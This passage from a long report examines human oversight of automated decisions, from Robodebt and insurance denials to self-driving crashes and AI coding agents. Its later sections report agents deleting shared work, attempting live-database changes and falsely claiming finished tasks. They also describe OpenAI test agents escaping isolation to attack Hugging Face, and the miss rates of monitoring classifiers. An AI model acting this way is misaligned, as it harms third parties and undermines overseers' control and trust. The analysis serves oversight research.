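Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew which objects a classifier confuses could disguise its vehicles, and the details of a target may expose an informant. But armed forces could publish a good deal without helping an enemy much, such as how many autonomous weapons they have reviewed, how many they have rejected and how often officials have waived the review. They could also publish how long an officer typically spends on a proposed target and the results of tests with deliberately planted errors. Without this information, outsiders must rely on official assurances, leaks and the occasional inquiry after someone has died.

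## Human review in public agencies, insurance and cars

Armed forces can keep most of their records on supervision secret. Civilian agencies and companies find this harder because commissions of inquiry, auditors and judges can demand their documents. In most of the cases below, an organisation had said that a person would check the machine's output, and the records partly show what that person did.

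### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The government used the scheme to try to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, and relied heavily on a method called income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was set up in 2022 to examine it.

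Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records give income for the year. Averaging spreads the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, although she declared everything correctly.

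Anyone who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake. Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. The scheme sent her a notice and left her to prove what she had earned, sometimes years earlier. If she didn't reply, the scheme used the averaged figure.

The commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

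Many people had noticed the problem earlier. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful* reports that officials in the social services department warned in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The commission found that the proposal later put to the cabinet was misleading. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. They understood the error but could only cancel the debt in each case. The cabinet, which could have stopped the whole scheme, had approved a proposal that hid the legal difficulty.

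### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A scandal over childcare benefit brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities used a model to score benefit claims, and civil servants then reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities.

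One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The civil servants didn't learn why the model had given a claim a high score. Without a reason to check, a reviewer can only look for something wrong. The score was also easy to misread. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines it as the risk that an application is inaccurate, and inaccuracies are often honest mistakes.

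Even faultless reviewers couldn't have corrected the model's choice of files. In a hypothetical case, citizens and non-citizens each file 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain errors. The model sends staff 500 of the citizens' claims and 2,000 of the non-citizens'. If it picks no better than chance within each group, staff will find 25 errors among the citizens' claims and 100 among the non-citizens'. Every finding is correct, but a non-citizen is four times as likely as a citizen to face a demand for money. An agency that counts only the errors it finds will also conclude that non-citizens make more of them, and a model trained on those counts will send staff even more of their files.

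### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Polish job centres used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help an unemployed person could apply for. GISWatch explains that a clerk interviewed the person at a computer and the software scored each item of data from 0 to 8, with the total determining the person's profile. The clerk could refuse the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

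Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The score affects how much protection the woman gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. Officials say the officers accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit, gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision.

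That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure, since an accurate system would also earn a high approval rate. Three invented reviewers, each with 1,000 cases and 50 overrides, show how little the rate reveals:

| Reviewer | Machine's errors | Errors she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an accurate system | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overworked, with a poor system | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
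| Guessing | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

To tell them apart, an agency needs to know how often the machine is wrong. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the machine's answer. It should also record how long each decision takes and check whether the overrides were right. The pattern of overrides helps too. A careful reviewer should disagree with the machine more often on borderline scores than on clear ones, while someone who is guessing will disagree about equally often on both.

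AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks in Poland seldom overrode the profile because they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Neither reason concerns whether the profile was right. Clerks may have disagreed more often than the statistics suggest, because a clerk who disliked a likely result could have recorded the interview answers differently, which wouldn't have counted as an override.

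The Spanish evidence is harder to interpret. About 8% of the women whom VioGén scored at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm, and 14% is high for a category labelled low risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the New York Times found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

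The score may still be useful despite those 55 deaths. Women with a negligible or low score made up 56% of those killed. If they made up, say, 85% of all assessed women, the remaining women would have been more than four times as likely to be killed. The real difference in risk might be larger, because women with higher scores receive more protection, and when that protection works, the score looks like a false alarm.

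The deaths do show that officers accepted some low scores they should have questioned, or lacked the evidence to question them. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) considers VioGén's performance reasonable, but reports that police officers seldom have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the software blindly. That evidence supports Eticas's complaint better than the 95% figure does.

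### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had a system, PXDX, that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. Patients then sued, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats ProPublica's report that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

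At that speed, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. Reviews of five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours. Courthouse News relays the finding that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Nobody reads a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the average makes sense only if doctors signed the denials in batches.

Cigna called ProPublica's description of the review "incorrect". In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how and when it uses PXDX (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). The company describes PXDX as a simple, industry-standard process for common and relatively cheap procedures, "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing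 Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

Cigna may be right that no AI is involved, though comparing two codes against a list is still an algorithm. If the codes are enough to settle a claim, the list determines the outcome and the doctor's signature is a formality. But a doctor can't exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds if the claim requires it.

Appeals are a poor substitute for that judgement. The patients allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At that rate, about 600 of the 300,000 denials would have been reviewed again.

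In March 2025 a federal judge let claims on behalf of a wider group proceed. He dismissed three of the plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PXDX hadn't processed their insurance claims. Like the early Workday ruling, this was a decision on a motion to dismiss, so it doesn't establish that the doctors skipped the files.

### UnitedHealth's prediction tool

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns patients who need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed a tool called nH Predict. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, and others have joined them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies used the tool to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. They also allege that employees who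 departed from the tool's predictions faced discipline, which would give reviewers a strong reason not to disagree with it.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth asked the court to examine first whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and to allow broader demands for evidence only if those patients got past that stage. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting discovery this way would cause delay and duplicate litigation.

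The broader evidence matters because nobody can tell from one file whether a reviewer was free to disagree. Even a doctor who signed every denial may have had good reasons. Comparing thousands of predicted discharge dates with the dates payment stopped would reveal much more, as would managers' instructions to their staff. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the patients had requested (Becker’s, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

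No court has yet ruled on what the tool did. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the first deadline for expert evidence on group status to 14 September. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the "filed rate" rule, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has on file. The patients argued in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company should have raised this defence months earlier.

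### The moral crumple zone

The insurance lawsuits target the companies, but after an accident the blame often falls on the person at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

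One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The two at the controls had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane's controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less space to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

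Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. She writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, but she thinks those perceptions can influence official findings. She doesn't claim that operators are innocent or that every accident fits her account. One exception is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known.

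### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but didn't rule out charges against Vasquez.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigators' report, reconstructs the last few seconds:

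- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car detected Herzberg. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never worked out where she was going.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so would only soften the crash.
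- About one second before impact, Vasquez looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash. It had removed the second operator from the car, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators.

Much of this fits Elish's description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). None of the people who programmed the braking delay or removed the second operator faced a criminal penalty.

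But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. When Elish wrote, it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking down at the screen she used to monitor the car. The NTSB later found that she was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. She had been trained and could brake at any moment, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. They also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People predictably do this kind of monitoring badly, and Uber had removed most of what might have helped her do it.

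### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs were blaming the car although the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. They also said McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the system's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about a system that only assists them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video with a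 caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025 the jury put most of the responsibility on McGee and about a third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the case was still pending in July. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded a brief arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

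McGee didn't absorb all the blame, so in this case the crumple zone failed to protect the manufacturer. One reason may be that lawyers had six years between the crash and the verdict to examine the design and the advertising. This was also a civil case, unlike the one in Arizona, so the jury could divide responsibility by percentage. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and the driver is by far the easiest defendant to identify.

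### What the reviewers had to work with

| Case | Time per decision | Information | Authority to overrule | Penalty for overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No routine staff check | Averaged income, no payslips | Tribunals, one debt at a time | Not applicable |
| Dutch benefits | No figure | A flag without its reasons | Staff reviewed by hand | Not documented |
| Polish job centres | Too little, clerks reported | The clerk's own interview | Yes | Clerks feared supervisors |
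| VioGén | No figure | The officer's own evidence | Yes | Not documented |
| Cigna (as reported) | 1.2 seconds | Codes, file unopened | Doctor signs | None reported |
| UnitedHealth (as alleged) | No figure | Predicted length of care | Disputed | Discipline |
| Uber test car | About 5 seconds | Clear view of a lit road | Yes | None known |
| Tesla | Seconds | View of the road | Yes | None |

Formal authority is the item these reviewers most often had, and the one that the European, British and Californian laws on automated decisions define most consistently. The Polish clerks could refuse any profile, and Cigna's doctors had the power to decide claims. But the reviewers lacked time, hadn't seen the evidence, or weren't confident that they could disagree without harm to themselves. A regulator who checks only whether the reviewer may change the result would approve most of the arrangements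 in the table.

The gaps in the table also matter. Spain has published how often its officers agree with VioGén but not how long they spend on each decision, which would be just as easy to record. Time per decision was the figure that made the Cigna story so damaging.

The two drivers could see the road, had full authority to act and had no reason to fear using it, but each was either looking for a phone or looking at one. Their cases suggest that a reviewer can have everything in the table and still fail by not paying attention, and that an organisation has to maintain that attention hour after hour. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. The NTSB said this "begins to address" the problem.

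## What users and developers control when AI agents act

The clerks and doctors in those cases reviewed decisions one at a time. An AI agent's user gives it one instruction, and the agent may then make hundreds of smaller decisions while carrying it out.

### From one instruction to hundreds of steps

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why some customers pay for shipping twice. The model chooses a first step, such as searching the shop's code for the word "shipping". The program that runs the model carries out the search and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. It may read a dozen files, run the shop's tests, change a few lines, install a missing package, and try something else if the tests fail. The model chooses the steps toward the goal the owner set, and it also decides whether "find out why" includes fixing the fault.

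Agent software asks for permission at certain points because some steps only read information, while others change files, use passwords or send data elsewhere. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user to approve every command and file change, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A user may spend the afternoon answering an agent's permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds per session. "YOLO" is a nickname for a mode that allows every action. At 20 seconds each, 300 prompts take 100 minutes, which reduces the time the agent saves.

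Many prompts also give her little to judge, because they show the proposed command but not what it will do to her files. A command that starts a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that users get the fullest information, such as a preview of the changed lines, when an agent edits a file. Most prompts concern commands, however, and for these the user typically sees one line of code. If the owner approves the setup command without opening the script, she is in the position of Roff and Moyes's button-presser.

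### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. As with the override rates in Poland and Spain, this figure alone is not enough to tell whether anyone is checking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more informative. It draws on millions of interactions and compares people with different amounts of experience:

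| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

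Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. These pauses let the user direct the work, but only when the model detects that something is unclear. If it confidently misreads the shop's code, it won't stop to check with the owner.

### Monitoring or neglect?

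Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. If they had stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less, not more. Supervising this way can also be sensible, since the shop's owner may learn more from seeing the agent head for the wrong part of the code than from approving forty commands one by one.

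The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%), compared with just under 2% for new users. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

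The two trends could also come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything without watching while others interrupt constantly, and the averages would look the same. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steer beginners towards approving each action.

Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions can accompany better work. In agents that other companies build on its models, it found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. People are less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to follow, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

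*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test, using a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026. It found that 57% watch their agent's output and intervene when needed, which fits the idea of monitoring, but 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. If developers were compensating for this elsewhere, those who give their agents more freedom should use more safeguards. The study tested 110 pairings of freedom in a particular activity with a particular safeguard and found no significant link in any.

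Carefully reading the finished code doesn't replace reviewing an agent's actions, because an agent that opens a file of passwords or deletes a folder may leave no trace in the code it delivers. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the finished code, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

Developers also intervene mostly for reasons other than danger. In the survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Correcting an agent's direction is part of control, but it gives weak protection against a harmful action that takes only a second. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful, with 70% often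 approving some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The survey is self-reported, and it can't establish whether the awareness or the habit came first.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found no single behaviour that consistently indicates effective oversight. Participants could keep prompting and approving while caring only whether the final result worked. They also supervised more closely when the stakes seemed high, so some of the reduced oversight was deliberate. Some users have probably moved to monitoring, but researchers can't tell how many by counting interruptions. They would have to plant errors in agents' work and see which users intervene.

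### Approval fatigue

Users may leave prompts unread out of trust or because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention caused by repeated requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid frequent prompts.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. Software that uses past approvals to infer what a user wants may treat fifty tired clicks of "yes" as a sign that she no longer wants to be asked.

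*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster and in greater numbers than their supervisors can follow. Reviewers start approving by reflex, then disengage, and may eventually lose the skills they would need to judge the work. This can happen long before a visible failure, so an organisation may believe its supervision works because nothing has gone wrong yet.

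Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. The user has to grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee consequences while pursuing her own goal. She also loses practice at the work, as Bainbridge's operators did. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless supervision could shape future agents, because developers train models partly on people's feedback.

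Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as chatbots and essay writing. The mechanism is plausible, but following the same supervisors for a year or two would be a much better test. The survey by Wu and colleagues does suggest that supervisors are already under strain. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of the developers, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

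Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help users regain an overview. Employers would rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. These measures take time, and customers pay for agents to save time, so a company that adopts them when its competitors don't may look slower.

### Software that approves software

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic offers an auto mode in which another model, a classifier, handles many of the approvals. It checks the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. Because there were so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9%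 to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" old versions of her code may mean only the copies on her own computer, not the ones she shares with colleagues. These errors concerned the user's reasons, which are the hardest part of tracking to automate. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

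### Thirty thousand agents

Automated checking is already normal inside Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises figures the company published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked more than a billion of their decisions that month, each before the action ran, and blocked about 21,000, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

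Reading a billion decisions in a month, at 20 seconds each, would take more than 22,000 people working eight hours every day. At this scale, people can instead control the system that does the checking. They decide what it looks for, set its thresholds and study the cases it sends them. But software selects those 50 cases, so people would also need to audit a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

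Anthropic reported at the same time that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The word comes from a scale by the research institute Epoch AI:

- At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At level 5, it works without any person, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached this level.

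By this definition, "leads" means that a person sets the task and the model decides how to do most of it, not that Claude decides what Anthropic should research. "Supervises" is vaguer. One researcher may check the design, data and code of an experiment, while another reads the summary and asks for the next experiment. Both could count as supervising at level 4, because the scale measures how much of the work the model does, not how much the person understands.

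The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could respond by adding reviewers, slowing the agents or reviewing less closely, and its estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work is compatible with any of these. That estimate is also rough, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that it used AI to evaluate AI's work. Figures on how long supervisors spend on a task, and how often they reject the result, would be more useful for judging human control.

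### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

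The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Control failed in more than one way, and each failure needs a different remedy.

OpenAI had authorised a test, not an attack on another company. People intended this limit, but the isolation meant to enforce it failed. Approval prompts would have been a poor remedy because nobody could answer them for 1,200 agents at once, so the isolation had to work without anyone watching it.

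OpenAI also failed to notice in time. It discovered who was responsible a week after the attack ended, and the victim had gone public by then. People can't use a stop button in time if they don't know there is something to stop. Late discovery also delays warnings to outsiders, who won't know to change their passwords or check their records until somebody tells them.

Accountability for the attack is a separate matter, and the record there is better. OpenAI published its account in August, METR and the research group Redwood published theirs, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios. OpenAI can be answerable for this particular attack without having foreseen it, just as the owner of a bad-tempered dog can be answerable for a bite without having foreseen whom the dog would bite. Liability law determines who has to pay.

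Less dramatic incidents mostly involve the first kind of failure. Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by its own agents includes deleting shared work after misreading an instruction and attempting changes to a live database. In each case the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user had authorised.

### Alternatives to approving every step

Developers have other ways to keep people in control. Some help with tracking, which means the system responds to human reasons. Others help with tracing, which means the system's actions lead back to someone who understands the system and answers for it.

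| Method | Tracking | Tracing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope and permissions | Yes, for reasons that someone has turned into a limit | Only if whoever set the limits understood them | In wide use; fails if set up wrongly |
| Approval of plans | Yes, as long as the agent keeps to the plan | Yes, if the approver understands it | Users want it; little proof that it works |
| Referral of irreversible actions | Yes, for the steps that matter most | Yes, if the prompt explains the effect | Few actions seem to need it |
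| Reversible work | Not by itself | No | Well established for code |
| Audits | Only for later tasks | Partly, by preserving the record | Few developers keep logs |
| Named responsibility | No | Half of it | Working examples, no measured effect |

**Limits** restrict which files, accounts and websites an agent can use, or how much it can spend. The shop's owner could give her agent a copy of the code but no access to customers' addresses. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such limits for scientific computing agents, which can read freely and can edit files in the user's own project folders. In the standard approval mode, they must ask before changing anything elsewhere, partly because an agent that could edit its own settings might widen its permissions. They must also ask before submitting any workflow, which is a series of computations.

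Limits on what an agent can do still work when the user is tired, unlike approval of individual actions. But someone must configure them correctly, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a finding that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a user might let an agent send emails so that it can report to her, then discover that it has also emailed customers.

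**Approving a plan** lets her judge the purpose and the general approach, which are easier to understand than 300 commands. But she may assume that the agent will follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The software therefore has to stop the agent when it departs from the plan. Developers seem to want this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

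The data are most promising for **referring irreversible actions** to a person. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million actions that only 0.8% appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session of 300 steps would produce two or three requests, and the owner could spend several minutes on each. The estimate is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, and a series of steps that look harmless can add up to something nobody can undo. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that screening by risk was the only approach claiming both high security and few prompts, and the only one no product had adopted, although Anthropic's auto mode comes close.

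**Reversible work** makes mistakes easier to correct when they are discovered late. Programmers already use version control, which records each change so that they can restore an earlier state. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check because those edits can be undone this way. Reversibility doesn't make an agent more responsive to its owner's reasons, but it lets her correct the results when the agent fails to respond to them. It doesn't help once a message has been sent or a secret has leaked.

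**Audits** can find patterns that no single approval would reveal, such as the research leader's agent declining meetings with students. They require a log of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey log or audit actions. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. In the same survey, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

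**Named responsibility** gives every agent an owner. PegasusAI Studio links each agent's actions to a particular user, so investigators know whom to ask. But tracing also requires understanding, which the named user may lack. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, because one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, each knowing things the others don't. It would be fairer to name several people, each for the part they control. The model's developer could answer for the model's tendency to overstep, the software company for the prompts and limits it offers, and the shop's owner for the task she set and the access she gave.

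## How people assign blame and what they want controlled

An organisation can name the person who answers for an AI agent, but jurors, customers and voters may still blame someone else. Several experiments have tested whether people judge differently when they read about an "agent" instead of a "tool".

### The same system described in two ways

In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, having expected about $10,000. The auction house told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused.

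In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave about 320 people an account of how a piece of AI-generated art was made. One group read about a human artist using the AI as a tool, and the other about an AI artist with human-like traits that acted independently. The second group held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less. The published test statistics imply small to moderate shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the artist's share shifted more, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

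The agent version therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the system towards the person who built it. But the two versions differed in both the behaviour they described and their wording, and Epstein and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of the two.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about a medical chatbot whose advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. They kept the events the same in each version and changed mainly the grammar. In the agent version, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

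On a scale from 1 to 100, students who read the agent version rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 on average, and the others rated it at 49.1. The averages for the company were 72.1 and 69.3. The agent wording had an effect only in statistical models that included experience with AI, where it made students with little experience hold the AI more responsible. In these models, the wording also appeared to reduce the company's responsibility, although the company's average was slightly higher in the agent version. These results are weak evidence for a general effect.

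*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". That could happen, but these experiments give little reason to think that making the AI the subject of a sentence would be enough.

### When the machine makes more of the decisions

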